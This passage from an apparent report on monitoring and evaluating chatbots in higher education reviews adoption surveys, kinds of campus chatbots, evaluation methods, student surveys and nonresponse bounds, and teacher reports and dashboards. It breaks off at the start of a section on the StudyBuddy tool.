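# Monitoring and Evaluating Chatbots in Higher Education

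## What universities deploy and what there is to monitor

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to messages in ordinary language. Most newer ones run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The same model can quote a deadline, explain a proof or comment on an essay draft. A *deployment* is a chatbot in use in a course or service, together with its model, instructions, materials and rules of use. The definition includes all of these parts because any of them can cause a fault. A tutor with a good model may still give away homework answers because an instruction is badly written, or quote last year's exam date because its syllabus is old.

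### How widespread use is

Nearly all students now use AI in some form. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 95% of 1,054 full-time undergraduates polled in the United Kingdom in December 2025 used AI, and 94% had used it to help with assessed work. Stephenson and Armstrong work for a think tank, the Higher Education Policy Institute, but their sponsor, Kortext, makes an AI study tool. Fewer students use AI regularly. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* reports that 57% of 3,801 American students surveyed in October 2025 used AI in their coursework at least weekly, including about one in five who used it daily. In the same season, 53% of the 80,626 students who answered a survey across the California State University system counted as regular users, according to the university's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026). Gallup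 recruited from an opt-in panel and the California survey was voluntary, so both may overrepresent students with strong feelings about AI.

Institutions have followed their students in adopting AI. In the British survey, 38% of students said their institution provides AI tools, up from 9% in 2024. In the United States, *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026) found that 61% of institutions give students generative AI through an institution-wide licence, up from 27% a year earlier. This figure needs some caution because only 130 of the 2,379 officers contacted replied. Teaching tools have spread much more slowly than general ones. While 72% of the officers reported buying or building AI for general use, only 29% had done so for instruction, barely more than the year before.

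### Four kinds of chatbot

The simplest chatbots are messaging bots, which send reminders and answer administrative questions. Georgia State University's Pounce texts students to help with enrolment, advising and academic reminders. Ohio State's *The Rise of Chatbots in Higher Education* (2025) lists it beside CSUNny, a similar bot at California State University, Northridge. Such bots should affect whether students register on time or file forms, so those are the natural actions to count.

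Other chatbots serve as tutors for one course and draw on its materials. JeepyTA, which a team at the University of Pennsylvania launched in 2023, answers students in a course's discussion forum. A language model without access to a course's syllabus may still give a plausible-sounding answer to a question about it. JeepyTA uses *retrieval-augmented generation* to address this problem. The OECD's *Generative AI as a teaching assistant* (2026), a chapter by researchers at the same university, explains how the method works. An instructor uploads the syllabus, readings and other documents, and software turns their passages into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. When a student posts a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model to use in its reply. If the materials don't answer a question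 about logistics, JeepyTA refers the student to the instructor or a human teaching assistant.

Course materials matter for questions about content as well as dates. In a course on educational data mining, a predictive model must be tested on students whose data was not used to train it. A general chatbot may well recommend a simpler way of splitting the data that is wrong for that course, though acceptable elsewhere.

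Teachers can also configure bots themselves through a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the software places ahead of each conversation to tell the chatbot how to behave. The prompt might tell the bot to ask for the student's own attempt before offering a hint, or to play a client whom the student has to interview. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design whatever they thought would help their classes. The instructors came up with 33 types of use, including coaching agents in 19 classes and role-play with simulated stakeholders in 8. A bot may not follow its system prompt, so the prompt is rather poor evidence of what students received. One instructor changed the prompt several times and found that the bot still answered the discussion questions for the students.

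Finally, universities license general assistants for a whole campus or system. California State University has offered ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's chatbot for educational institutions, to all students, faculty and staff since February 2025. The first contract cost $17 million, and the university has renewed it for three years at $13 million a year, according to NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). A general assistant comes without a *learning objective*, a statement of what students should be able to do by the end of a course or unit. Each course has to set its own, so it is hard to judge whether the purchase worked for the campus as a whole.

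### Monitoring and evaluation

*Monitoring* means collecting the same information about a deployment at regular intervals, such as a weekly count of questions the bot failed to answer, so that staff notice problems and changes. *Evaluation* means a study designed to judge whether a deployment achieves a stated aim, usually by making a comparison, such as between exam results in course sections with and without the bot. The number of conversations may rise because students like the tool or because the latest assignment was confusing, and a department would need an evaluation to find out whether students learned more than they would have otherwise.

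An evaluation can answer that question, but only for the version of the deployment that students used at the time. JeepyTA's team moved it from GPT-3.5 Turbo through two versions of GPT-4 to GPT-4o in under two years, and each switch made older results less informative about the current version. So a university that has evaluated a chatbot still has reason to monitor it. Few universities seem to do this systematically. In the survey by Flaherty and Custer, 47% of technology officers said their institution assesses AI tools for potential harm before students get them, and 21% said their institution regularly reviews the tools' safety.

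### From availability to unaided performance

Both activities have to follow the same chain: the tool is available, students use it, it changes how they study, and they can do more without it. The last step specifies "without it" because a student who hands in better homework with a chatbot open may have learned nothing. An *unaided test*, which students complete without AI, measures what they know rather than what the tool can produce. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found that high school students used plain GPT-4 as a "crutch" while practising mathematics and then did worse on their own. Safeguards in a tutoring version largely removed the harm.

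California State University made ChatGPT Edu available to everyone, and 84% of the students in its survey use ChatGPT, but only about one in four get AI tools through the institution. Many students apparently use their own accounts. If so, records from the campus licence cover only part of what students do with AI, and may leave out the most worrying uses.

Heavy use can also do nothing for learning. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) surveyed students at Dartmouth College and elsewhere in the United States between June and September 2026. Students reported using AI to make practice quizzes, but also copying its answers with little or no reflection. Such copying is *answer extraction*, using a chatbot to get solutions instead of working towards them. Its opposite is *scaffolding*, support such as hints or guiding questions that helps students do a task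 themselves. A count of active users does not distinguish between the two.

### One course, followed along the chain

An econometrics course at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile shows how to turn an objective into indicators, the measurable signs that each step has happened. The course teaches third-year students to estimate economic relationships from data, including basic methods for separating cause from correlation. A reasonable learning objective would be that students can work through an estimation problem and justify each step by themselves. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) describes building an assistant for the course from ten semesters of notes, problem sets and exams. University rules did not allow Gallegos to withhold the assistant from any student, so the paper's two experiments varied what students were told about it.

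Before the midterm, a randomly chosen third of the students received three emails encouraging them to use the assistant. Before the final exam, Gallegos randomised the students again, and about half received three emails on how to use it. The later emails supplied prompts that asked the assistant to act as a tutor, go step by step, set practice questions and help find mistakes in the student's reasoning, Gallegos writes in *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, published by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

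| Step in the chain | Indicator | Encouragement emails, before the midterm | Guidance emails, before the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is available | Student has access and knows the assistant exists | Access for all; awareness up 21 percentage points | Access for all |
| Students use it | Student reports using it at least once | Up 11 points | Not the aim of these emails |
| It changes how they study | Student reports tutor-style use (4 or 5 on a scale of 0 to 5) | No survey question on this; perceived usefulness did not change | Up 10 points |
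| They can do more without it | Exam score | No detectable change | Up 0.21 SD |

The last figure is a *standard deviation (SD) effect*, the difference between groups divided by the spread of scores, which lets readers compare results from different tests. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, 0.21 SD is about 3 points, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 58th percentile. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) lists trials with unaided tests whose effects range from about zero to 0.86 SD. The gain in Chile came from open-response questions, which require structured reasoning, and not from multiple choice. This is consistent with students having practised that reasoning.

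The encouragement got more students to use the tool but appeared to achieve nothing beyond that, and Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption. This may be right, but the midterm result supports it less than it seems to. The exam figures are *intention-to-treat effects*, which compare everyone offered something with everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. If a department offers a tutor to 100 students and 40 open it, the marks of all 100 count. This stops the keenest students from selecting themselves into the "treated" group, but it dilutes the result when few people respond. Here the emails raised use by 11 points. Even if each extra user had gained half an SD, a large improvement, the average for the whole group would have risen by only about 0.05 SD, far too little to detect among 303 students. (This estimate is rough, because students also reported using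 the assistant more often.) So the experiment is decent evidence that announcing a tool does little for marks, but much weaker evidence about whether the tool helps those who use it.

If the group's 0.21 SD gain on the final exam came entirely from the 10-percentage-point rise in tutor-style use, each student who switched would have had to gain about 2 SD. The emails may also have improved the work of students who already used the assistant as a tutor, or the true effect may be smaller than the estimate. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because the assistant did not track individual use and students themselves reported whether and how they used it.

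A university that monitors only attendance and satisfaction can also miss a gain in learning. In the trial by Li and colleagues, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD, but the researchers detected no change in course evaluations or in engagement, which they measured by attendance, homework completion or time in the course software, depending on the class.

### What education technology brings to the task

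People who study teaching software had ways of handling these problems before language models arrived. *Program evaluation* begins with a theory of change, a written account of how an intervention is supposed to produce its result. The chain above is a minimal example. A theory of change is useful mainly because the team commits to indicators before the results come in and knows where to look if exam scores don't change.

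In *design-based research*, researchers and teachers build something, test it in a class, revise it and try to work out why the revision helped. JeepyTA's team does something close to this with essay feedback. Before students receive any comments, the team runs the bot on sample essays, reviews the output with the instructor and rewrites the prompt where necessary. The method suits a tool that nobody yet knows how to design well. But the people who design the tool usually also evaluate it, and after several revisions there may be no clean comparison left.

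*Learning analytics* uses the records students leave in course software, including their chatbot conversations. Four of the 25 instructors Li and colleagues interviewed used chat logs to find out what their students were struggling with. A human reader or an *LLM judge* (a language model instructed to label or score conversations) has to label the messages before anyone can count things in a log.

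Researchers check such labels with *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement between two raters beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance. If two raters each mark half of 100 messages as answer extraction, they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. Raw agreement overstates reliability when a behaviour is rare. If each rater marks only 10 of the 100 messages, the agreement expected by chance rises to 82, so even agreement on 90 gives a kappa of only about 0.44.

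*Short improvement cycles* came to education from industry and health care. A team makes one small change, measures one thing for a few weeks, and then keeps or drops the change. For example, a teacher might add a line to the system prompt telling the bot to ask for an attempt first, then compare how often it gives a full solution in the two weeks before and after the change. This is a small *feedback loop*, in which a finding leads to a change in the deployment and the team then measures the effect. The method takes little effort, but its results are easy to misread. Instructors in the trial by Li and colleagues noticed that students used the bots more as assignment deadlines approached, so two weeks that include a deadline will differ from two weeks that don't, regardless of any change to the prompt.

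## What students say: surveys and ratings

The easiest way to find out how well a chatbot is working is to ask students. They can report whether they trust its answers, why they stopped using it, and other things that staff would struggle to learn otherwise. Students are less reliable judges of how much they have learned from it.

### Four ways of asking

A *one-click rating* is a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a score that a student gives to a single reply. The software stores the rating with the reply, so staff can easily find the replies that students disliked. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, studied like and dislike buttons in a compulsory online English course at a university, where an automated system commented on errors in students' essays. Students who clicked "dislike" could add a reason. All the reasons they gave concerned wrong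 explanations or badly placed highlighting, which are complaints specific enough for a developer to act on.

Few students click the rating buttons, though. In the English course, students rated about 3% of the comments they viewed. These ratings came from 259 of 1,899 students, and 92% of the ratings were likes. Half the students never opened the grammar feedback, so they could not rate it.

Students may answer more often when asked at a natural pause. In an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, an AI tutor comments each time a student's code fails a test. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *The Missing Evaluation Axis* that students rated the tutor's comment on about 38% of sampled submissions, although rating was optional. The five options ran from "helpful, all fixed" to "misleading or wrong feedback", so students reported what had happened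 as well as their opinion.

Ratings also tend to cluster near the top of the scale. *Bridging LMS and generative AI* (2025) describes a course assistant whose average ratings ranged from 4.57 to 4.77 out of 5, depending on the kind of question. For general course information, 81% of ratings were fives and about 5% were ones or twos. If the share of ones and twos doubled and the share of fives dropped by the same amount, the average would fall only from 4.64 to about 4.47. Staff who monitor a tool like this should therefore count the low ratings rather than watch the average.

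Short surveys during term can reveal a problem in time to fix it, but students soon tire of them. *A Large-Scale Observational Study on Obtaining Lightweight, Randomized Weekly Student Feedback* (Kim, Thille and colleagues, 2026) examined a way round this in 103 computer science classes. Software emailed each student about twice a term, in randomly chosen weeks, so instructors heard from a different part of the class each week. The questions were about the course in general, but instructors could add their own, so it would be easy to include one about a chatbot.

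Students answered 39.8% of these requests. In a class of 200 over ten weeks, about 40 students would get the email each week and 16 would reply. Sixteen replies are enough to notice that something has gone wrong, but too few to measure a change of several percentage points. The first term of use made no measurable difference to end-of-term course ratings. In classes of under 250 that kept using the method, ratings of learning rose by only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale with each further term.

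*End-of-course surveys* suit judgements that take time to form, such as whether students would rather have a human tutor. They come too late to help the students who answer. In the classes that Kim and colleagues studied, 68.3% of students completed the ordinary end-of-term evaluation. Surveys about chatbots and AI have had much more varied luck:

- O'Regan and Kokaram (2026), in *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering*, offered course credit and heard from 36 of 43 students.
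- *An Educator-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent for Scaffolded Feedback in Conceptual Database Design* (2026) reports 31 replies from 63 students to an optional survey.
- Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, received 8 replies from a class of 41.
- *Pilot Study on Student Public Opinion Regarding GAI* (2026), on students' views of generative AI, had 3 replies from 68.

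*Focus groups* bring together perhaps six to ten students and a moderator who asks open questions and follows up on the answers. They are good at uncovering the reasons behind students' opinions. In one earlier study that Kim and colleagues describe, students told researchers they would get fed up with weekly surveys, and several proposed two a term instead. A rating scale would have shown that students disliked weekly surveys, but not what they wanted instead. A focus group cannot show how common an opinion is, because it is small and one confident speaker can sway the rest. Students who abandoned a tool after a day are also unlikely to volunteer to discuss it for an hour. Focus groups work best before a survey, to find out what to ask, or after one, to explain an odd result.

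### Three rounds at KAIST

Repeated surveys can show whether students' opinions change, which a single survey cannot. For *A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of an LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant*, Kweon, Nam and colleagues (2025) surveyed students three times in a 14-week graduate course on AI programming at KAIST, a research university in South Korea. Their assistant answered questions using the course's slides, code and lecture recordings. Of the 477 students enrolled, 472 agreed to take part in the research. Students had to complete the surveys to finish the course, but their answers did not affect their grades.

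Before, during and after the deployment, students rated the chatbot's helpfulness, trustworthiness and reply style from 1 to 5. They also rated how comfortable they felt asking it questions compared with asking a human teaching assistant, using −1 for less comfortable, 0 for the same and +1 for more comfortable.

Average trust rose from 3.27 to 3.51, still well below the 4.38 that students gave human instructors. The style rating rose from 3.71 to 3.92, close to the instructors' 4.07. Comfort rose from 0.58 to 0.65, a change small enough to be due to chance. Helpfulness fell slightly, from 3.64 to 3.54, but this average combines two groups whose ratings moved in opposite directions.

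| Exchanges with the assistant | Students | Helpfulness before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 6 | 3.50 | 3.62 | 3.66 |
| 18 to 99 | 53 | 3.58 | 3.72 | 3.76 |
| 5 to 17 | 69 | 3.56 | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| 1 to 4 | 107 | 3.72 | 3.55 | 3.26 |
| All users | 235 | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.54 |

Students who used the assistant at least five times came to think more highly of it, while those who tried it once or a few times were disappointed. Kweon and colleagues suggest that longer use helps students see the tool's value. It is at least as plausible that students who got a good answer early came back and those who got a poor one stopped using it. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations because students chose how much to use the assistant.

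The surveys were more informative about which students benefited from having another way to ask questions. Before the course, 58% of students said they had at some point held back a question from a human instructor because they felt uncomfortable, feared being a burden or worried that the question was silly. After the course, these students gave the assistant a comfort score of 0.76, against 0.47 for the others, and averaged 13.2 exchanges with it, against 7.8. A department that wants to help hesitant students could reasonably track the gap between the two groups from year to year.

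Two details of the survey design could be improved. The wording changed between rounds, with students first saying how helpful they *expected* the assistant to be and later giving their opinion after using it. The fall among light users is therefore partly a gap between expectations and experience, and does not mean that the assistant got worse. The midterm survey also reminded students that they had answered the question before, which may have encouraged them to give consistent answers.

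Another weakness is that 237 students never used the assistant. They also had to answer the surveys, but the published averages for "all" students match those of the 235 users alone. The 237 students' reasons for not using the assistant would have been among the most useful results.

The researchers also asked about problems with the assistant but analysed only the answers of students with at least five exchanges, which left out those whose opinion had dropped. Among the frequent users, 69 reported no problems and 22 complained of slow replies, the most common complaint. The researchers found no significant difference between the assistant's response times and ChatGPT's. They attribute the complaints to the assistant showing nothing until the whole answer was ready, whereas ChatGPT displays its answer as it writes. The students had noticed a real problem, though they could not have been expected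 to know its cause.

### High scores and what lay behind them

Instructors can require students to answer a survey or give them marks for doing so. O'Regan and Kokaram gave master's students in motion-picture engineering at Trinity College Dublin 1% of their course grade for completing one. On average, the students rated the assistant 4.22 out of 5 for supporting their learning, but only 2.78 when asked if they would prefer it to a real tutor.

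Students could consult the assistant during one open-book exam, and 89% agreed that it had improved the experience. But in their written comments, only 12 of the 36 students clearly favoured allowing it in such exams, while 14 opposed it. One student used it "mainly so that I'm not disadvantaged by everyone else using it". Students can rate a tool as helpful to them even when many of them would prefer that nobody had it.

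O'Regan and Kokaram warn that their survey statements were all worded positively, which probably raised agreement, and that offering credit for completing the survey may have biased the results. Credit attracts students who would otherwise ignore the survey, including some who click through it for the mark. Because accounts were anonymous, the researchers also could not check whether the satisfied students had used the assistant most.

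Rumble and colleagues deployed LEA, a tutor with chat, tutoring and quiz modes, in a master's course on machine learning at Abertay University in Scotland. All eight students who answered the survey said they were satisfied with LEA overall and trusted its accuracy, although five had used it only once or twice. But to guard against careless agreement, the survey also included some *reversed items*, statements that a satisfied student should reject. Three of the eight agreed that they did *not* trust the information in chat mode. The same three agreed that they would have learned as much without LEA, while also saying that it had helped them learn.

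The most likely explanation is *acquiescence*, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. If so, it also partly explains the unanimous satisfaction. With only eight people, as Rumble and colleagues acknowledge, real distrust remains possible.

The students were more critical when asked specific questions. Only three of the eight agreed that the tutor adapted properly when they said they were unsure, and one described pasting the tutor's own words back to it to move the conversation along. Two reported that the quiz repeated questions, and one of them said this made it unusable. All eight still agreed that the quiz mode was useful for testing their knowledge.

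The eight students also agreed that the quiz questions matched the course content well. In an earlier automated check, an LLM judge scored 6,600 quiz items from sessions with simulated students on how well they matched the course's objectives. The average was 0.751, below the target of 0.80. Both results may be right. Students can easily see that a question is on the correct topic, but the automated check also found signs of too much recall and too little reasoning, which students are less likely to notice while answering. The LLM's scoring may also have been too strict, and the eight students did not see the same questions. A teacher could settle the matter by comparing a sample of questions with the learning objectives.

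### Does satisfaction track learning?

The ratings from the English course give some reason to doubt that students' ratings reflect the quality of the comments. Coyne and colleagues asked four experienced teachers to score comments that students had viewed or rated. The average was 4.12 out of 5 for comments that students liked and 3.83 for those they disliked, a difference that could be due to chance. Students gave only 45 dislikes and the teachers often disagreed with one another, so the study could have missed a weak relationship between students' ratings and teachers' scores.

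One version of the feedback used fixed templates and usually didn't explain why something was an error. Teachers scored it about a point lower than the two versions that a language model wrote. Among the students who rated the feedback, the template version still earned 90% likes, compared with 93% and 95% for the others.

At Berkeley, Niousha and colleagues found that students rated feedback higher when their next edit followed its advice and when the edit worked. They conclude that ratings are more closely tied to this behaviour than to teaching quality. Behaviour was the more consistent predictor, but measures of behaviour and of teaching quality each improved the fit of a statistical model by only about half of one percent, so most of what leads students to rate feedback as helpful is still unexplained.

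Unlike these comparisons, a randomised experiment by Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions*, measured learning directly. They recruited 197 university students online for a session of about an hour on designing teaching materials. Some received fixed feedback that educators had written in advance. Others received AI feedback tailored to their answers, along with the most relevant lecture slide and optional narration.

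Both groups improved from the first test to the second, and the researchers found no significant difference in learning between them. But the students with AI feedback reported less mental effort (6.2 on a ten-point scale, against 7.2) and more satisfaction (4.46 out of 5, against 4.19), and they found the feedback clearer. A department with only the survey results would probably have concluded that students learned more from the AI feedback.

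Psychologists have a likely explanation for such gaps. People often take *fluency*, the ease with which they absorb information, as a sign of understanding. A chatbot's explanation tends to be tidy and aimed at exactly the question the student asked. The student can follow every step, and following a solution feels much like being able to produce one. The difference appears only in a test, where nobody supplies the steps. The same effect could also lower the ratings of a good tutor. A chatbot that requires an attempt before it gives a hint makes studying feel harder, and students may rate it lower for doing what the teacher intended.

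The results from Zhao and colleagues are consistent with this account but do not test it, because none of their survey questions measured how much students thought they had learned. Making study easier can also improve it when students would otherwise have spent the effort decoding a confusing explanation.

Students who have used AI can judge its effect fairly well. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Middlebury College students with access to AI estimated on average that it had added 3.0 percentage points to their test scores, close to the measured 3.9, whereas those without access imagined a gain of 25.5. Ratings can also fail to reflect a real gain, as course evaluations did in the trial by Li and colleagues.

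A high rating is weak evidence of learning. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because students will not keep using a tool they dislike, and a sudden fall in ratings is a good reason to look for a fault.

### What the missing answers could change

Suppose a university asks 1,000 students whether they are satisfied with a chatbot, and 250 answer, 200 of whom are satisfied. The university will probably report 80% satisfaction, but nobody knows what the other 750 students think. The true figure could be anywhere from 20%, if none of them is satisfied, to 95%, if all of them are.

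The gap between these two bounds always equals the share of students who did not answer, here 75 percentage points. Surveying more students at the same response rate, such as getting 2,500 answers from 10,000, would not narrow it. The usual margin of error, about 5 points either way for 250 answers, does not cover this problem because it accounts only for chance in a random sample, and these 250 students chose to respond.

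The same arithmetic works for the real surveys:

| Survey and question | Students in class | Answered | Agreed | Share of answers | Possible share of class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Regan and Kokaram: assistant supported my learning | 43 | 36 | 30 | 83% | 70% to 86% |
| *An Educator-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent*: would use this feedback again | 63 | 28 | 16 | 57% | 25% to 81% |
| Rumble and colleagues: satisfied overall | 41 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 20% to 100% |

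The most positive result is also the least certain. The Trinity survey has by far the narrowest uncertainty range, which is a good argument for offering credit despite its drawbacks.

The true figure is seldom at either extreme, but ordinary differences in who responds can still mislead. If only the 128 KAIST students with five or more exchanges had answered, average helpfulness would have appeared to rise from 3.57 to 3.76, although it fell among all users. A voluntary survey that reaches mainly regular users could easily produce this mistake.

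A small follow-up survey of randomly chosen students who did not respond can narrow the range considerably, and it improves the estimate more than the same number of extra answers from volunteers. Suppose the university picks 75 of the 750 nonrespondents at random and, by phoning or paying them, gets an answer from every one. If 45 are satisfied, the best estimate for all nonrespondents is 60%. The estimate for the whole class is then 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 60%, or 65%, give or take about 8 points.

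### Designing a better survey

**Surveys should include non-users.** A survey inside the chat window reaches only students who still use the chatbot. Staff should send it to everyone on the class list and begin by asking whether they use the chatbot, have stopped using it, or have never tried it. Students who never tried it cannot rate its answers, but they can explain why they didn't try it, as O'Regan and Kokaram invited non-users to do. Students who stopped can describe their last attempt.

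Four or five core questions should keep the same wording and scale in every survey, and staff should send them at the same point relative to major deadlines. The first survey should also ask what students expect, but staff should not use those answers as a baseline for later ratings of experience. If students enter the same private code each time, staff can compare the same people's answers across surveys and avoid mistaking a change in who responds for a change of opinion.

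Students' answers about specific events are more useful than general praise, which is easy to give but hard to act on. In *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor*, Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser (2026) asked 39 students in an introductory Python course in Linz, Austria, about particular things the tutor did. Students agreed fairly strongly that it gave hints instead of complete solutions (4.18 out of 5), but less that they could build new solutions from those hints (3.36). The lower rating gives a teacher something to work on. However, these answers describe the tutor rather than the students' own behaviour. In the logs, students asked it outright to write the code in 47 of the 304 requests that the researchers categorised.

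It also helps to ask about each task separately. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), 293 cybersecurity students rated a tutor as better at solving problems than at clearing up confusion, a difference that a single question about usefulness would not have shown. A good item might ask students whether, after they last took a problem to the chatbot, they solved it themselves, copied the answer, asked a person or gave up. Students are less likely to agree automatically when choosing between such options than when rating a list of flattering statements.

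Every result should come with the number of students in the class, the number who had used the chatbot and the number who answered that question. Response rates should also be compared between survey rounds. The survey with 3 replies from 68 students followed one in summer 2025 with a clearly higher response rate, so any apparent shift in opinion between them could reflect who replied. For the chatbot in the worked example, "200 of the 250 students who answered were satisfied, and 750 did not answer" is a better summary than "80% satisfaction".

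## What teachers and support staff report

Teachers can judge a chatbot's answers against things students do not yet know, such as what the course covers, which notation it uses and which topics matter most. A correct answer may still dwell on a method outside the syllabus, and a student new to the topic will probably not notice. One instructor in the trial by Li and colleagues worried that the bot would use terms and symbols the class had not learned, and added instructions to prevent this.

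Teachers also see the same class from week to week, including students who never open the chatbot. They may notice that students ask different questions in class, hand in weaker drafts or stop coming to office hours. In *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026), a study of the course chatbot PeteChat, teaching assistants reported that homework scores were often above 95% while exam performance fell. They blamed heavy use of general tools such as ChatGPT, and said students often pasted a teaching assistant's advice into ChatGPT instead of working through it.

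Some problems appear only in the next course. Gu, Santo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 computing instructors at American institutions for *To Police or to Guide*. One described students who had reached a later course but sometimes could not assign a value to a variable, one of the first things a beginner learns. Support staff can also notice problems with messaging bots afterwards. If students keep phoning about a form after the bot has explained it, the explanation probably needs work.

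Teachers' observations are usually more reliable than their explanations. Six of the 25 instructors Li and colleagues interviewed mentioned changes in how students sought human help, such as fewer emails and office-hour visits. One was unsure whether this was good or bad. Students may be getting quick answers to small questions from chatbots, or they may have stopped asking larger questions.

Counting visits helps, but the counts need interpreting too. Ellis, Farghally and colleagues (2026), in *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)*, give figures for a second programming course at Virginia Tech:

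| Semester | Students | Forum posts per student | Office-hour visits per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 571 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | 597 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 480 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autumn 2025 | 442 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

In autumn 2025, the course allowed students to use language models for the first time and also introduced test retakes. Students who wanted to look through their first attempt had to do so in office hours, which became busier again that semester. A teacher who remembered only the new AI policy could easily attribute the extra visits to it.

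### Interviews, weekly logs and transcripts

Li and colleagues interviewed instructors for about 25 minutes each, asking what they had wanted AI to do and what actually happened. The interviews were semi-structured, which left room for follow-up questions. In a structured interview, every teacher gets the same questions in the same order, which makes the answers easy to compare. Nineteen of the 25 instructors said the AI had been useful in practice, 13 described uneven use, and 9 described technical trouble or repeated adjustments.

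These figures count the instructors who raised a subject, so they are minimums. The 19 who did not mention changes in help-seeking may have seen them too. To find out how common a change is, the interviewer has to ask every instructor about it directly. A survey can do this with many more teachers, and the University of Maryland surveyed instructors as part of its trial of AI tutors.

End-of-term interviews also depend on memory. A weekly log of three or four questions avoids much of this problem. Teachers might record whether they saw a wrong or off-syllabus answer, what confused students in class, how many students came to office hours and how many chatbot conversations they read. The log should include a box for "nothing to report", because otherwise a missing log could mean either that the week was quiet or that the teacher was too busy to fill it in.

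Staff meetings can serve the same purpose. At Virginia Tech, the instructors and their 18 teaching assistants met for an hour each week. The assistants graded students' written reflections on how they had solved problems, and in the meetings they discussed what students said about seeking help and using AI. Some assistants were surprised to read that students found them intimidating, which may be one reason students prefer to ask a chatbot.

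In *transcript review*, teachers read a sample of real conversations. The sample should be random, because conversations that students complained about will make the bot look worse than it is. A conversation of a dozen messages takes perhaps three minutes to read, so twenty take about an hour. If one conversation in ten contains a serious fault, a random sample of twenty has an 88% chance of including at least one faulty conversation. If the rate is one in fifty, the chance is only about 33%. An hour's reading will therefore probably find common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Teachers can also hold test conversations to try questions that no student has asked yet.

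Teachers can also review chatbot answers as part of their normal work. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) describes a large mathematics course in which a model answered questions on the discussion forum, and the instructor could endorse, edit, comment on or delete its answers. Students had asked 569 questions by 25 November 2025, and the instructor had endorsed 26.3% of the responses unchanged. A busy instructor may leave a good answer alone, so the rest were not necessarily bad. Edits and deletions are clearer evidence of a fault. Staff on CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, have also corrected answers from their AI tutor.

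### Dashboards and what teachers did with them

Some tools let teachers read every conversation. *LLteacher* (2025) describes one that lets statistics instructors open each student's exchanges about an assignment. *Embracing AI-Driven Change in Education* (Cosaro and Russo, 2026) describes another, at Bocconi University in Milan, that lets instructors read conversations, filter them by date or student feedback, and export them. About 550 of the 2,300 students in the seven pilot courses (24%) used the assistant, and few instructors would have time to read everything those students wrote.

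A *dashboard* condenses conversations into counts, charts or short summaries. Instructors interviewed for *Generative Lecture* (2025), a study of interactive lecture videos, thought that patterns of confusion across a class would be more valuable than detailed logs of individuals. Ma, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions*, tried a level of detail between these two. After each session, a second model summarises what the student was trying to do, the kinds of prompt they used and possible risks, such as relying on direct answers.

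Six instructors explored this dashboard for about 30 minutes, using 230 sessions from an earlier programming class. They rated it 4.67 out of 5 for saving time, but nobody timed them doing the same job with transcripts. Some wanted to see the prompts and replies behind a summary, at least for students at risk. This seems reasonable, because a model can misread a conversation and a teacher who sees only the summary cannot catch the mistake. The trial took place in a workshop, so it gave no evidence on whether the dashboard would change anyone's teaching.

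*ITAS* (Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides, 2026) describes a tutoring system used in a graduate quantum computing course at Old Dominion University. The instructor could ask a separate chatbot about students' activity. The chatbot reported that some students had stopped watching a lecture at around 42 minutes, and that the exercises covered nothing from the rest of the lecture. The instructor revised the exercises mid-semester to include that material. To find out whether the revision worked, the instructor would have had to check whether students then watched to the end.

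The important clue came from video and exercise records rather than from students' questions to the tutor. The course had only five students, so a short talk with each might have uncovered the same problem. The instructor had also designed the system.

Dashboards for other classroom software suggest how teachers might use such summaries. *Trajectories Through Parsons Problems* (2026) studied a dashboard for puzzles in which students put jumbled lines of code in order. In the pilot, an instructor used the dashboard's automatically generated slides to go over common mistakes in class. In the main deployment, one of the two instructors used the dashboard but still wanted to look at students' actual attempts before deciding what to do.

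Live dashboards can alert a teacher during class. The *ClassAid* (2026) dashboard does this when a student clicks "dislike" on the AI's feedback three times within one task. Such an alert may miss most struggling students if they click the button as rarely as the students in the English course that Coyne and colleagues studied.

### StudyBuddy: easier teaching, similar marks

Yunus, Gay and Lee (2025), in *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness*, compared lecturers' reports with exam results and chat logs. They surveyed and interviewed 20 lecturers at a vocational education institute in Singapore before anyone had decided what to build. The lecturers said that students struggled with the volume of material before exams, that the same questions kept coming up, and that there was too little time for individual feedback.

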